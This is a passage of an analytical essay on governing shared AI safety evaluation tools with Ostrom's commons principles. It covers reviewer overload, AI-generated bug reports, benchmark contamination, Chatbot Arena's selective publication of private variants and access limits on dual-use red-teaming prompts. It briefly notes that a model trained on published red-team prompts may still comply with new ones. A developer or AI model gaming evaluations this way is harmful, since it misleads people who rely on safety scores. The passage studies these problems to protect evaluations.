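The organisation behind the project also changed. Jay Bailey, the project's technical lead, said in a forum comment that Arcadia ran the project under contract to the institute, that the developers were contractors and that a restructure was under way. By September 2026 the maintainer was Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating advanced AI.

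### The history beside Ostrom's principles

The project had paid maintainers for most of this period, so its history is weak evidence of how volunteers would manage alone. They might have restricted contributions sooner or found more ways to share the reviewing. Even with a contract, a professional team and willing contributors, the project ran short of review time. The project's accounts do not compare response times, errors or the number of returning contributors before and after each change, so it is unclear whether the new rules helped.

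Arcadia and its successor did not present these rules as an application of Ostrom's work. The table shows the closest match for each principle.

| Principle | Closest arrangement | First dated evidence | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only approved people may submit pull requests | September 2026 | Closely for contributors, but anyone may still use the tests |
| 2. Rules that fit conditions and match taking with contributing | The institute, a major user, pays for upkeep; authors maintain the tests they list | January 2025 for the contract, May 2026 for the register | Partly, since other large users have no stated duty to contribute |
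| 3. Collective choice | Contributors proposed and endorsed response times | Autumn 2025 | Weakly |
| 4. Monitoring | Volunteers checked one another's tests, and staff reviewed them | 2025 | Closely in the cohorts, less so for the register |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | None | None | Absent |
| 6. Cheap and quick dispute settlement | The appeal command | 2026 | Only for blocked listings |
| 7. Freedom to organise | The maintainers changed the rules of a project with government backing | May 2026 | Unclear, since no published guarantee protects this freedom |
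| 8. Nested enterprises | Small cohorts, then a register of separate repositories | 2025 for the cohorts, May 2026 for the register | Mostly superficial |

The project adopted its strictest boundary last, after trying mutual checking, response targets and a register. Unlike the boundary at Törbel, it lets outsiders use everything and stops them only from making repairs without approval. It protects the maintainers' time, which is the scarce resource.

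Contributors had some influence over how quickly reviewers should respond. But the project's accounts describe no vote on the register or pre-approval, both of which affected contributors far more. The maintainers asked for feedback on future plans for the register, which is consultation rather than a share in the decision.

Monitoring fits Ostrom's principle more closely because the institute used the evaluations and paid the people who reviewed them. But the institute was only one of many users, unlike the Nepalese households that supervised their own forest guards. The project also runs some of its software tests every night, but the guides include no schedule for rerunning every evaluation on a known model to see whether its score has changed.

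A failed check on a listing is a quality gate rather than a light sanction. It applies to the submission, not the person, is the same for a tenth mistake as for the first, and ends once the contributor fixes the fault. Pre-approval is not a sanction either, because it shuts out people who have done nothing wrong.

For now, the register is closer to a directory than to a federation. It resembles a nested enterprise because many independent projects sit under one central list, but authors who list tests there have no shared task like the Bacarra-Vintar dam. They look after their own code and have no stated role in running the register or maintaining the common software.

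## What can be used up in a shared safety tool

Anyone may download Inspect Evals, but only approved people may submit changes to its code. This difference makes sense only if submitting a change uses something up and downloading does not. The code itself cannot run out, as the critics of Ostrom's principles point out. But a working safety tool also needs people to review changes, questions that models have not seen, money to run models, and users who trust the scores, all of which can run short in different ways.

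| Part of the tool | What one person's use does to others | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Nothing | It does not need to |
| Review time | An hour spent on one submission is lost to the rest | New hours come each week, as long as the maintainers stay |
| Held-out test items | A leak spoils them for everyone, and repeated testing gradually wears them out | Someone has to write new ones |
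| Donated computing credit | A dollar spent on one run cannot pay for another | The donor has to give more |
| Trust in results | A wrong score makes people doubt the other scores | Slowly, through checks and repairs that users can see |

Credit is the simplest case. If a laboratory donates $5,000 in credit and a trial run costs $100, the project can pay for 50 runs. The maintainers hold the account and can easily turn people away, so the credit is closer to a private good than to a common-pool resource such as a fishery. It becomes a common-pool resource if the project automatically runs every pull request at its own expense, because any stranger can then spend the credit by submitting code.

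Trust is different because people lose it when a score turns out to be wrong and they cannot tell which other scores have the same fault. Relying on a score does not use up trust.

Linåker and Runeson make the same distinction for open data, where the resources for upkeep can run short but the data cannot.

### Attention as the scarce resource

Nadia Eghbal made this argument about open source in her book *Working in Public* (2020). According to *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), a reader's summary, she set out to study the lack of money but changed direction because so many maintainers said they felt overwhelmed. Many projects had plenty of willing contributors, sometimes too many or the wrong kind. She concluded that finished code is a public good, but that producing it works like a commons in which contributors use up the maintainers' attention. *Making is Show Business now* (2020),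 an essay that discusses her work, calls this an "upside-down" tragedy of the commons.

Maintainers' attention fits the definition of a common-pool resource quite well. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue or a pull request, so maintainers cannot easily stop people from asking for their time, and an hour spent on one request is unavailable for others. But unlike the fish in a shared fishery, maintainers can refuse requests. They have no duty to read a submission, and they can leave for good when they have had enough.

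Eghbal calls a contribution extractive if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to the project. The maintainers of LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, have adopted the rule that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. They used to be more generous about reviewing weak patches, partly as an investment in people, because a patch showed that its author was interested and might become a regular contributor. A patch is much weaker evidence of interest now that an AI agent can write it.

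An invented example shows how the cost can rise. Suppose a project receives 30 submissions in a month, each takes two hours to review, and the maintainers accept half. They spend 60 hours and accept 15 changes, which is four hours for each. The next month 60 submissions arrive and the maintainers accept a quarter. They again accept 15 changes, but they spend 120 hours, or eight for each. In general,

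hours per accepted change = hours per review ÷ share accepted.

If an accepted change is worth six hours of the maintainers' time, reviewing was worth the time it took in the first month but not in the second. If the maintainers have only 60 hours, they will get through half of the second month's queue and accept seven or eight changes. The people who sent the extra submissions may have spent a few minutes on each, so, like Hardin's herders, they bear little of the burden they create.

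The maintainers' workload depends heavily on how long it takes to reject a submission. If they could recognise a bad one in 15 minutes, the second month would take them about 41 hours, less than they spent in the first. A flood of submissions therefore takes up less of their time when the entries are obviously bad than when they look plausible.

### AI-generated reports and pull requests

Maintainers were short of time before generative AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research that linked the growing number of open pull requests to strain on reviewers. The best-documented surge in submissions since then has hit curl, the data-transfer tool. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, and companies that buy support pay for some of the maintenance, so reliance on volunteers does not fully explain the pressure on curl.

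Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, says curl was receiving three or four security reports a week in September 2025. A team of seven assessed them, spending from a few hours to several days on each. Junk reports written by AI, known as slop, were a growing problem. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one about a crash that never happened, in a function that did not exist.

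By spring the slop reports had stopped, but the workload was heavier. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), almost every report in April was written with AI help, and most were very good. Between 15 and 16 per cent identified real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, though he had only asked informally on social media.

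The number of reports kept rising. On one Thursday in May, 18 arrived within 24 hours, about as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. In late October, about ten a day arrived for several days, according to his *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. The same email describes a steep rise in pull requests made partly with AI. Their quality was uneven, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes they sent.

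Better accuracy has not solved the problem. In 2025 curl's maintainers worked through 809 possible faults found by two AI tools, and Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of 17 October 2025 that about 15 per cent led to confirmed problems. A year later curl joined a scheme in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects with its models. On 5 November 2026 the company sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be no bug at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the fault it described.

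The scan was therefore right about 41 of 45 problems. The maintainers still needed days of intense work to reach first verdicts, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. No user had ever run into most of the problems, so some of these accurate reports may have failed LLVM's test of being worth the time, but maintainers have to read a report before they can tell. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that a project cannot disregard real vulnerabilities just because AI found them, since that would leave its users exposed.

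Reports also take time that maintainers could spend on other work. In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg recalls in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that they could at last review queued pull requests and return to code they had neglected. The month was not a clean experiment, because maintainers also went on holiday and the number of open issues and pull requests rose. Still, his account is what we would expect if security reports had been taking time from ordinary review.

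AI can also increase the time available for review. Inspect Evals has Claude check new listings, and curl uses AI tools to review code. If such tools could reliably confirm and repair faults on their own, human hours would matter much less. That had not happened at curl by October 2026, when *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) described all the key maintainers as overloaded.

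An evaluation repository should expect similar batches. A model could read the scoring code of every test overnight and report dozens of plausible faults, many of them real. Someone would then have to check each report and work out which published scores the real faults affected. Inspect Evals would have had no time for this in autumn 2025, when it expected to have fewer than 45 of the 68 hours it needed.

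### How test questions wear out

Volunteers' review time is renewed every week, but a leaked test question can't be made secret again. Contamination can begin when someone posts the questions on a public website and a company later copies the site into its training data.

Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can really solve half of them. If it has memorised the answers to 40, it will get those right and about half of the other 160, for a total of 120. It scores 60 per cent instead of 50, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that memorisation raised it. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more capable than it is. In a red-teaming test, contamination can do more harm, because a model that has learned to refuse the published prompts may still comply with new ones.

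Even careful users can reveal a test's questions, because running it on a commercial model usually means sending them to the model's developer. The developer may promise not to train on the questions, but the project can rarely check whether it keeps that promise.

Questions can also wear out without leaking, through repeated private testing. Suppose a company has ten variants of a model, all equally able, and tests each one. The scores will differ by chance. If the company publishes only the highest, it publishes the luckiest. The chance that all ten fall below their true level is only 1 in 1,024. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then on average

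best of ten scores = true score + 1.54 × standard error.

A 100-question test has a standard error of 4.6 points when the true score is 70 per cent. If ten variants all have that true score, the best result among them would average about 77. The best result would be above the true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two variants and about 2 with 27. The gap is smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because they then share some of their good or bad luck.

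A single selection of this kind does not ruin the test, since anyone who ran the winner again on fresh questions would expect a score of 70. The damage lasts longer if the company repeatedly adjusts its model and keeps whatever changes raise the score. Each result reveals a little about the hidden questions, and after many rounds the model is fitted more to those questions than to the ability they were meant to measure. A limit on private attempts would then protect the test for everyone, as a catch limit protects a fishery.

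### Chatbot Arena

Private testing led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models that began in 2023. Its shared input comes from volunteers, who type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

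In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested several variants privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten in the first three months of 2025. Academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers acknowledged that they worked at Cohere, which had models in the same ranking.

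The team then entered one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers stopped at two copies to divert less of the volunteers' time. Volunteers could have cast up to 54,000 votes on Meta's 27 variants if each needed 2,000, the number the site once required before announcing a score.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any company could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in. It also welcomed testing that helps companies find their best model.

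The researchers' larger figures came from a simulation, and the operators were right to object that its results depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The two identical copies allow a more direct estimate. Their margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the standard error is almost 11 points if these are 95 per cent intervals. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21. These gains are much smaller than 100 points, but the copies show that 17 points could be enough to pass four competitors.

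New votes reduce the bias, as the operators said, but this takes time. If the site combines 3,000 votes from private testing with 3,000 new ones, about half of the bias remains.

The two sides also seemed to disagree about who received the volunteers' prompts, which companies can use for training, but their figures for open models are close. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data. The operators accused them of putting the share of open models at under 9 per cent, and said the true figure was 40.9. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7 per cent for models whose developers release only the trained model for download, which add up to 38.6 per cent.

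The prompts are valuable as training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The operators replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human voters. But the extra data barely improved the model's performance on other tasks, which suggests that the model had learned to do well on this kind of test more than it had improved in general.

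In their reply, the operators promised to state openly that all companies may test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. If more than ten models had been in private testing at once, they would also label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, though ten is enough for a gain of 1.54 standard errors. The researchers had asked the operators to publish every private score and limit each company to a few variants, but the operators promised neither in the reply. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its abstract refers to Meta only as "one provider".

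### Canary strings and private test sets

Projects have two common ways to protect their questions. One is a canary string, a long random code that a project puts in every file of its test and nowhere else. A company can then search its training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Researchers can also ask a finished model to complete the code. If it can, it was almost certainly trained on at least one of the files.

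Adding a canary string takes little effort, but the method depends on companies' cooperation. It also fails when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. A model that can't complete the string may still have seen the questions, so the string can reveal contamination but cannot rule it out.

The stronger protection is for a small group to keep the questions private, run the test and publish only the scores. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of this approach, uses the term "private evaluation" for any organisation that hides all or part of its process, including Chatbot Arena. Secrecy slows leaks, but it doesn't reduce selection unless the group also limits attempts or publishes every result.

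Secrecy is a particular problem for a project that depends on volunteers, because outsiders cannot find wrong answers in questions they are not allowed to read. The checking falls on the few people who hold the questions. One compromise is to publish half of the questions and keep the other half, matched for difficulty, private. Volunteers can use the public half to repair the code. If a model scores 80 per cent on the public questions and 65 per cent on the private ones, the project has good reason to suspect contamination and replace the public half.

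### Defects as pollution

Contributors take up reviewers' time, but they can also add bugs to the project. Hardin's essay discussed pollution as well as pasture. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the cost of disposal, while everyone downstream shares the harm. In *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) argue that Linux contributors are in a similar position. They gain status when their changes are accepted, but some of those changes contain bugs, which accumulate in code that everyone uses. The community's task is to keep the number of bugs in that code low.

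Zhou and Ianchenko compare Linux with the international trade in electronic waste. They find good evidence of all eight of Ostrom's principles in Linux, but weak monitoring, sanctions and nesting under the Basel Convention, the treaty that governs the waste trade. More than half of its parties had failed to report comparable statistics in 2013. They conclude that the principles can also guide efforts to control shared harms, and that clear boundaries and nested organisation matter most.

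These two cases are weak evidence for that conclusion because Linux and the waste trade differ in far more than their rules, and the study did not measure how many defects Linux's rules kept out. The comparison with pollution is more persuasive than the test of the principles, especially for evaluations, whose faults can stay hidden for years.

Suppose a repository receives 20 new tests each quarter, and four of them have a hidden scoring fault. If reviewers catch three of the four, one faulty test gets in each quarter, and the repository has eight after two years. If the reviewers are overloaded and catch only two, it has 16. A shortage of reviewers' attention leads to more pollution, and users who learn of the faulty tests may stop trusting the sound ones too.

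Some defects arise without anyone doing anything wrong, as when an update to a shared library breaks a test. They are like silt in a canal, which builds up even if all the farmers behave well.

The two readings also differ on people who report faults. Anthropic sent curl 45 findings, which took up a great deal of attention and so were a burden under Eghbal's reading. Under Zhou and Ianchenko's, they were a clean-up because they helped the maintainers remove defects from the code.

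### Which of Ostrom's tools each reading calls for

If the main problem is a shortage of reviewers' attention, a project needs Ostrom's rules about taking from a shared resource. It can define who may submit changes, limit how many each person has open at once, and ask people who submit tests to review other people's in return. These measures apply her first two principles to reviewers' time. Donated credit needs the same kind of rule, such as a spending limit for each contributor.

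Held-out questions and volunteers' votes need limits on use as well as monitoring. Singh and colleagues suggested allowing each company perhaps three private variants at a time and publishing every score. The limit would ration the votes, and publishing the scores would let everyone see who had used them. A company that leaked questions or hid its attempts could lose access temporarily, or permanently if it did so again.

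If defects are the main problem, the number of submissions matters less than what gets into the official release. The important boundary is then the one that limits who can approve changes, and the most useful measures are careful monitoring before approval, penalties that grow with repeated carelessness, and small teams that know their own part of the code. Old tests also decay even when nobody has done anything wrong, so the tool needs provision, meaning that someone has to rerun and repair them.

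A limit of two open submissions per person would protect reviewers from a flood of new tests, but it would also delay a careful user who had found five broken scorers.

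## Whether to limit who may contribute and who may use

A cap on open submissions is a kind of boundary, the subject of Ostrom's first principle. In her cases, one boundary usually did several jobs. At Törbel, for example, the same citizens used the pasture, maintained it and had a say in its rules. A shared safety tool has three separate boundaries:

- *Use:* who may run the tool and read its code.
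- *Submission:* who may propose changes.
- *Approval:* who may accept changes into the official release.

An open licence removes the limit on who may use a tool, but not the limits on who may submit changes or approve them. Robles and German (2026) explain in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* that such a licence lets anyone inspect, change and share the code but gives nobody a right to have a change reviewed. The dispute is mostly about limits on submission. Limits on approval cause little argument, because even projects that take pull requests from everyone let only a few people merge them.

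Research on villages cannot settle whether to limit who may contribute to a shared AI safety tool and who may use it. Cox and colleagues found that successful groups usually knew who their users were, but those users generally also looked after the resource. Under Ostrom's principle, a boundary must be clear but need not be narrow. A project that accepts pull requests from everyone and names its approvers has a clear boundary. Inspect Evals now has a narrower one, accepting pull requests only from people it has approved in advance, but it does not explain how to get approved.

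### What wikis lost by requiring accounts

The best evidence on the drawbacks of such limits comes from wikis, websites that visitors can edit. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose sites cover subjects such as television shows and video games. Most of these wikis let people edit without an account, but in 2012 Wikia's staff gave the researchers a list of 181 that had started to require one. Hill and Shaw kept the 136 that had been active enough and where unregistered editing had actually stopped, and compared the weeks just before and just after the change.

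They looked for a sudden jump at the moment of the change. Their model gives each wiki its own level and its own curved trend, so that steady growth or decline does not count as an effect:

log(expected edits per week) = the wiki's own level and trend + effect of the account rule.

The rule's estimated effect on bad edits, meaning edits that another user later undid completely, was −1.477. Since e^−1.477 is about 0.23, bad edits fell by 77 per cent, from 44 to 10 a week in a typical wiki. Good edits, meaning those that nobody undid, fell by 34 per cent, from 617 to 409. The typical wiki therefore lost about six good edits for each bad one it avoided.

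People who already had accounts also made about 37 per cent fewer good edits, although they could log in as before. Hill and Shaw infer that edits by strangers, even poor ones, prompt regular members to respond. The number of new accounts rose by 22 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant once the researchers left out the largest wikis.

The wikis' administrators chose to make the change, and the study had no comparison group of similar wikis that stayed open, so something else may have changed at the same time. It also covers only eight weeks after each change. Good edits fell in 86 wikis but rose in 50, so the average is a poor guide to what any one project should expect.

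Still, the result matters for safety tools because creating an account is a small obstacle, and waiting for a maintainer's approval takes more effort and could deter more people, both careless and careful. The comparison is weak in other ways. Anyone can undo a bad wiki edit in seconds, whereas a maintainer may spend hours on a pull request before rejecting it. Only one in 31 edits in the study was undone, while some code projects reject most of what strangers send. Hill and Shaw accept that a barrier might be worthwhile where each bad contribution does a lot of damage.

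A rough calculation shows how much the mix of submissions matters. Suppose each review takes two hours, a good change is worth six hours of the maintainers' time, and a limit deters the same shares of good and bad work as in the wikis. Deterring a bad submission saves two hours. Deterring a good one costs four, because the project loses six hours of value and saves two hours of review. The limit is worth having if

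0.77 × 2 × bad submissions > 0.34 × 4 × good submissions,

which is true once bad submissions make up more than about 47 per cent of the total. A project that rejects three-quarters of its submissions would gain from the limit, and one that rejects a quarter would lose.

Both kinds of mistake can harm an evaluation repository more than this. A hidden scoring fault can mislead people for years, and a stranger who notices that a popular test is broken may save far more than six hours. The two percentages also come from wikis, and a limit on pull requests may deter quite different shares.

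### Vouching, closed pull requests and caps

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined 294 popular repositories and found that in 2025 the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged was 18 per cent below what earlier trends predicted. Early in 2026, as machine-written submissions kept arriving, some projects began to limit who could submit.

Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch that February. Willison (2026) explains that nobody can contribute to a project using it until an existing contributor vouches for them, which can be done with a comment on GitHub. Contributors can also "denounce" very bad users, which blocks them. According to the system's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the effort of submitting a change no longer shows that someone deserves trust, so trusted people should vouch for others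 openly. Each project decides who may vouch and what happens when someone is denounced.

Others refused outside code altogether. In January, Ruiz (2026) announced in *Stay away from my trash!* that the drawing tool tldraw would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. He did not object to AI-written code, and he produces it himself. The Ladybird web browser project did the same in June. Kling (2026) wrote in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a substantial patch is no longer a reasonable sign of good faith. An attacker can now produce a patch that looks serious with little effort, and one well-hidden fault in a browser can expose all its users.

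Robles and German offer a more mundane reason. A maintainer with a coding agent can often make a change faster than they can check a stranger's version of it, so outside code is worth less to the project. They found several such restrictions among 209 projects with policies on AI contributions, which suggests that the practice was still unusual. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) also describes milder rules, such as asking contributors to get approval before submitting large changes.

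| Project | Who may submit code | What other people may do |
|---|---|---|
| Kilo Code | Anyone, up to three pull requests at a time | The same |
| Ghostty | People a maintainer has vouched for | Report problems, join discussions, ask for a vouch |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | People the project invites | Report and analyse problems |
| Inspect Evals | People approved in advance | Report faults with logs, propose tests for the register |
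| PocketBase | Existing collaborators, as a temporary rule | Use and copy the code |
| Ladybird | Maintainers | Report bugs, test websites, discuss design |

GitHub made such limits easier to impose. In February, it let maintainers turn pull requests off or restrict them to collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it let them cap how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once and exempt a list of trusted people (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Later that month, it let them accept bug reports only from collaborators (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). If a safety tool's maintainers used this last setting, they would stop hearing from strangers who find broken scorers, unless they offered another way to report.

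There is little evidence on whether these measures work. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes grateful maintainers of three projects but gives no figures on review times or the quality of submissions. Ruiz and Kling announced their rules before they could have measured the results, and no published study appears to have compared projects before and after they adopted Vouch or closed their pull requests. Latent Space's *PR not welcome* does report figures from the software company Vercel, whose own agents were writing 25 to 35 per cent of one project's merged pull requests within four weeks, but that resulted from using agents rather than from excluding people.

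Caps on open pull requests may not do much. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* traced 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop to 1,074 people, and the median person had opened just one. Maintainers closed half of the rejected requests within about six hours. Most of these people would probably never have reached a cap of two or three open requests, unless they had others that nobody flagged. A cap would do more to limit the few people who send dozens, including one who opened 52. But even they can avoid it by spreading their requests over many projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to prevent this.

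Projects can also set conditions on the submission instead of the person. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 67 per cent of 229 practitioners said they were likely to ask contributors to show that they understood their changes, while 39 per cent said they were likely to adopt identity checks or endorsements. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly found that reviewers judging AI-assisted work from newcomers gave most weight to what the newcomer did during the review, such as providing evidence of testing and responding to failed checks. Only 23 per cent considered an active GitHub profile highly or extremely influential.

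For an evaluation, the condition could be logs from a run on a known model, with a short explanation of any answers the scorer had trouble marking. Someone who had tested the evaluation would already have most of this. A determined cheat could invent it, but a reviewer could check by rerunning a few questions.

### Where the next maintainers come from

Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's maintainers started by sending patches to projects they cared about. Matt Fisher likewise joined Inspect Evals as a volunteer and became its main senior engineer six months later. Newcomers are the most obvious candidates to become maintainers, and they also replace the knowledge lost when members leave, as *You can contribute if you* (2026) notes. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* warns of a "rigidity trap", in which closing a project to outside contributions relieves its maintainers at once but the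 shortage of successors appears only years later.

Few newcomers become maintainers, though. dparkmit (2026), in *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, used Claude to analyse about 143,000 pull requests that outsiders sent to 18 open-source AI projects. Roughly 22,500 people had at least one merged, and about one in six of them had a second. At most one in 80 ever gained the power to merge other people's work.

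Suppose an evaluation repository has four maintainers who each stay for four years. It needs one replacement a year, so at a rate of one in 80 it would have to merge work from 80 new people a year. Few such repositories attract that many. Open pull requests are therefore a slow way to recruit maintainers, and closing them may do less harm than the objection implies. But a project with so few candidates has good reason not to turn any away. The rate may also be higher in volunteer projects, since many of the 18 hire their core members.

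Newcomers were finding it harder to get their work accepted even where nobody had formally shut them out. Over the 18 projects' whole history, maintainers merged 52.5 per cent of the first pull requests they decided on. In 2026 the rate was below half at almost all of the projects. The number of submissions did not explain which projects' rates had fallen most, and dparkmit could not identify the cause. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) also found lower merge rates for newcomers and fewer tasks labelled as suitable for beginners.

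Vouching still lets newcomers join, but Robles and German expect it to favour people who resemble the existing members, since people tend to know others like themselves. That would be a particular problem for safety tests, because a group of programmers who all know one another may miss a mistake that a biologist would see at once. Closing submissions also stops outsiders from fixing neglected problems themselves, which is their best way of getting those problems fixed.

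Defenders of closed projects reply that newcomers can prove themselves by reporting and discussing problems. This argument is stronger for evaluations than for most software, because a report showing, with logs, that a scorer accepts wrong answers is better evidence of someone's judgement than a patch that an agent may have written. But someone has to notice the people who write such reports and offer them a larger role. Fred Schott, who closed outside pull requests at Flue, a framework for building AI agents, admitted to Latent Space that a project that keeps narrowing who can contribute has nobody to take over when its maintainers are away.

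Contributors can also join through training programmes such as Arcadia Impact's cohorts. Maintainers could close pull requests to the general public and still recruit this way, though they would need someone with the time to run the programme.

### Limits on use

All these projects let outsiders keep using their software. But some safety tools are dual-use, meaning that they can help attackers as well as defenders. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards show the model's developer what to fix, but they also show attackers what to try. Test questions and answers about dangerous subjects may teach people about those subjects as well as measure what a model knows. WMDP addresses this problem by asking about knowledge close to the dangerous kind and removing sensitive material before publication.

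When an attacker downloads a red-teaming tool, the victims are people who use the attacked system, or members of the public who have never heard of the tool. The download leaves the tool unchanged, whereas a fisher who takes too much leaves less for the other fishers.

The farmers Ostrom studied watched one another partly because a neighbour's theft could leave them short of water. Maintainers may lose nothing when someone misuses their tool, so they need some other reason to prevent it, such as concern for outsiders or a legal duty. They are also unlikely to see the misuse, because an attacker can act in private, unlike a fisher at Alanya. Quotas would not help much either, because limiting downloads does little good if a capable attacker already has a copy, whereas a fishing quota works by reducing the total catch.

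A licence also does little to keep attackers out. The standard definition of open source rules out terms that exclude particular people or purposes, and an attacker would ignore such terms anyway. The holder has to withhold the dangerous material itself, and has to decide before release because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

| | Who sees the questions or prompts | Main benefit | Main cost |
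|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everyone | Anyone can rerun the test, correct it and work on the weakness it reveals | Attackers get the same material |
| Gated access | People the holder has approved | Outside experts can still check the test | Someone has to vet applicants, and approved users may leak the material |
| Private test set | The few people who run the test | The material is least likely to spread | Few people can find mistakes, and everyone else has to trust the scores |

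Those who favour open release argue that attackers often know the methods already, while defenders cannot repair a weakness they have not heard about. Another reason, from Benkler's argument about roads, is that nobody can predict who will make good use of a tool. Those who favour restriction reply that an attacker needs only one method that works, and that repairs take time. The two sides disagree about how much a release adds to what attackers can already do, and how quickly it leads to a repair.

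Whether to limit access depends on the material. If a developer can fix the weakness that a prompt exploits, the finder can report it privately and publish the prompt after the repair. Gated access or a private test set makes more sense for hazardous knowledge, because no software update would make it safe to publish later. The code that sends questions to a model and marks the answers usually adds little to an attacker's abilities, so a project can release it openly and restrict only the dangerous files. Volunteers could then maintain most of the tool without seeing those files.

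Vetting applicants takes up the maintainers' time. If 200 people apply in a year and each application takes half an hour to check, the maintainers spend 100 hours on vetting that they could have spent on review. Vetting also tends to favour applicants from well-known institutions over students and independent researchers, whose credentials are harder to verify.

The gate also becomes weaker as more people pass through it. If each approved user independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the files in a year, then

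chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ,

where n is the number of users. The chance is about 10 per cent with ten users and 87 per cent with 200. A project that needs outside experts to check hazardous questions therefore has a good reason to choose a few of them carefully. The restricted files are then common property in Ostrom's sense, even if the code around them remains open to everyone.

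## Checking work, graduated sanctions and settling disputes

Once a project has decided who may take part, someone still has to check participants' work, respond when they break a rule and handle any arguments that follow. An expert trusted with hazardous questions can still put a wrong answer in the answer key, and an honest newcomer can submit a broken scorer. Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth principles call for monitors who are users or accountable to them, penalties that start light, and a local way to settle disputes with little effort or expense.

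### Why a canal is easier to watch than a test

Irrigators who take water in turns do much of their monitoring just by showing up for their turns. In Ostrom's account, a farmer near the end of his turn would like a few more minutes, and the next farmer would like to start a few minutes early. The next farmer waits nearby so as not to lose any of his time, and each one's presence deters the other from cheating. If one of them does cheat, the other sees it at once and has good reason to object, because he loses water.

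Some groups also appoint guards. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) describes systems in which all the users take turns guarding and others in which they pay guards from a common fund. She also cites an analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries, in which local people with a right to harvest were more likely to watch one another, and the forests were in better condition where they did.

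People who use a shared evaluation rarely see one another's work in passing, and even someone looking at the results may not notice a fault. Suppose a test relies on an AI model to judge whether answers are harmful, and that model's developer replaces it with a more lenient version. Every model tested afterwards will look safer, and no error message will appear.

Errors can therefore survive for years in a test that everyone uses. MMLU, released in 2020, has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, and AI companies long quoted their scores on it when they announced new models. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 5,700 of the questions by hand, 100 from each subject. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of all the questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or two options that were both correct. They found errors in 57 per cent of the virology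 questions they checked.

A much smaller audit would have been enough to raise the alarm. If a share *e* of the questions is faulty and a reviewer picks *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

At MMLU's overall error rate, checking 45 randomly chosen questions would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. This would take less than four hours at five minutes per question. In virology, checking five questions would have given a 98 per cent chance. Finding one error does not show how many others there are, but it is a good reason to check further.

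The formula assumes that reviewers recognise a mistake when they see it. A farmer can notice water in the wrong field without training, but it may take a virologist to notice that a virology question has the wrong answer.

### Trials of community monitoring

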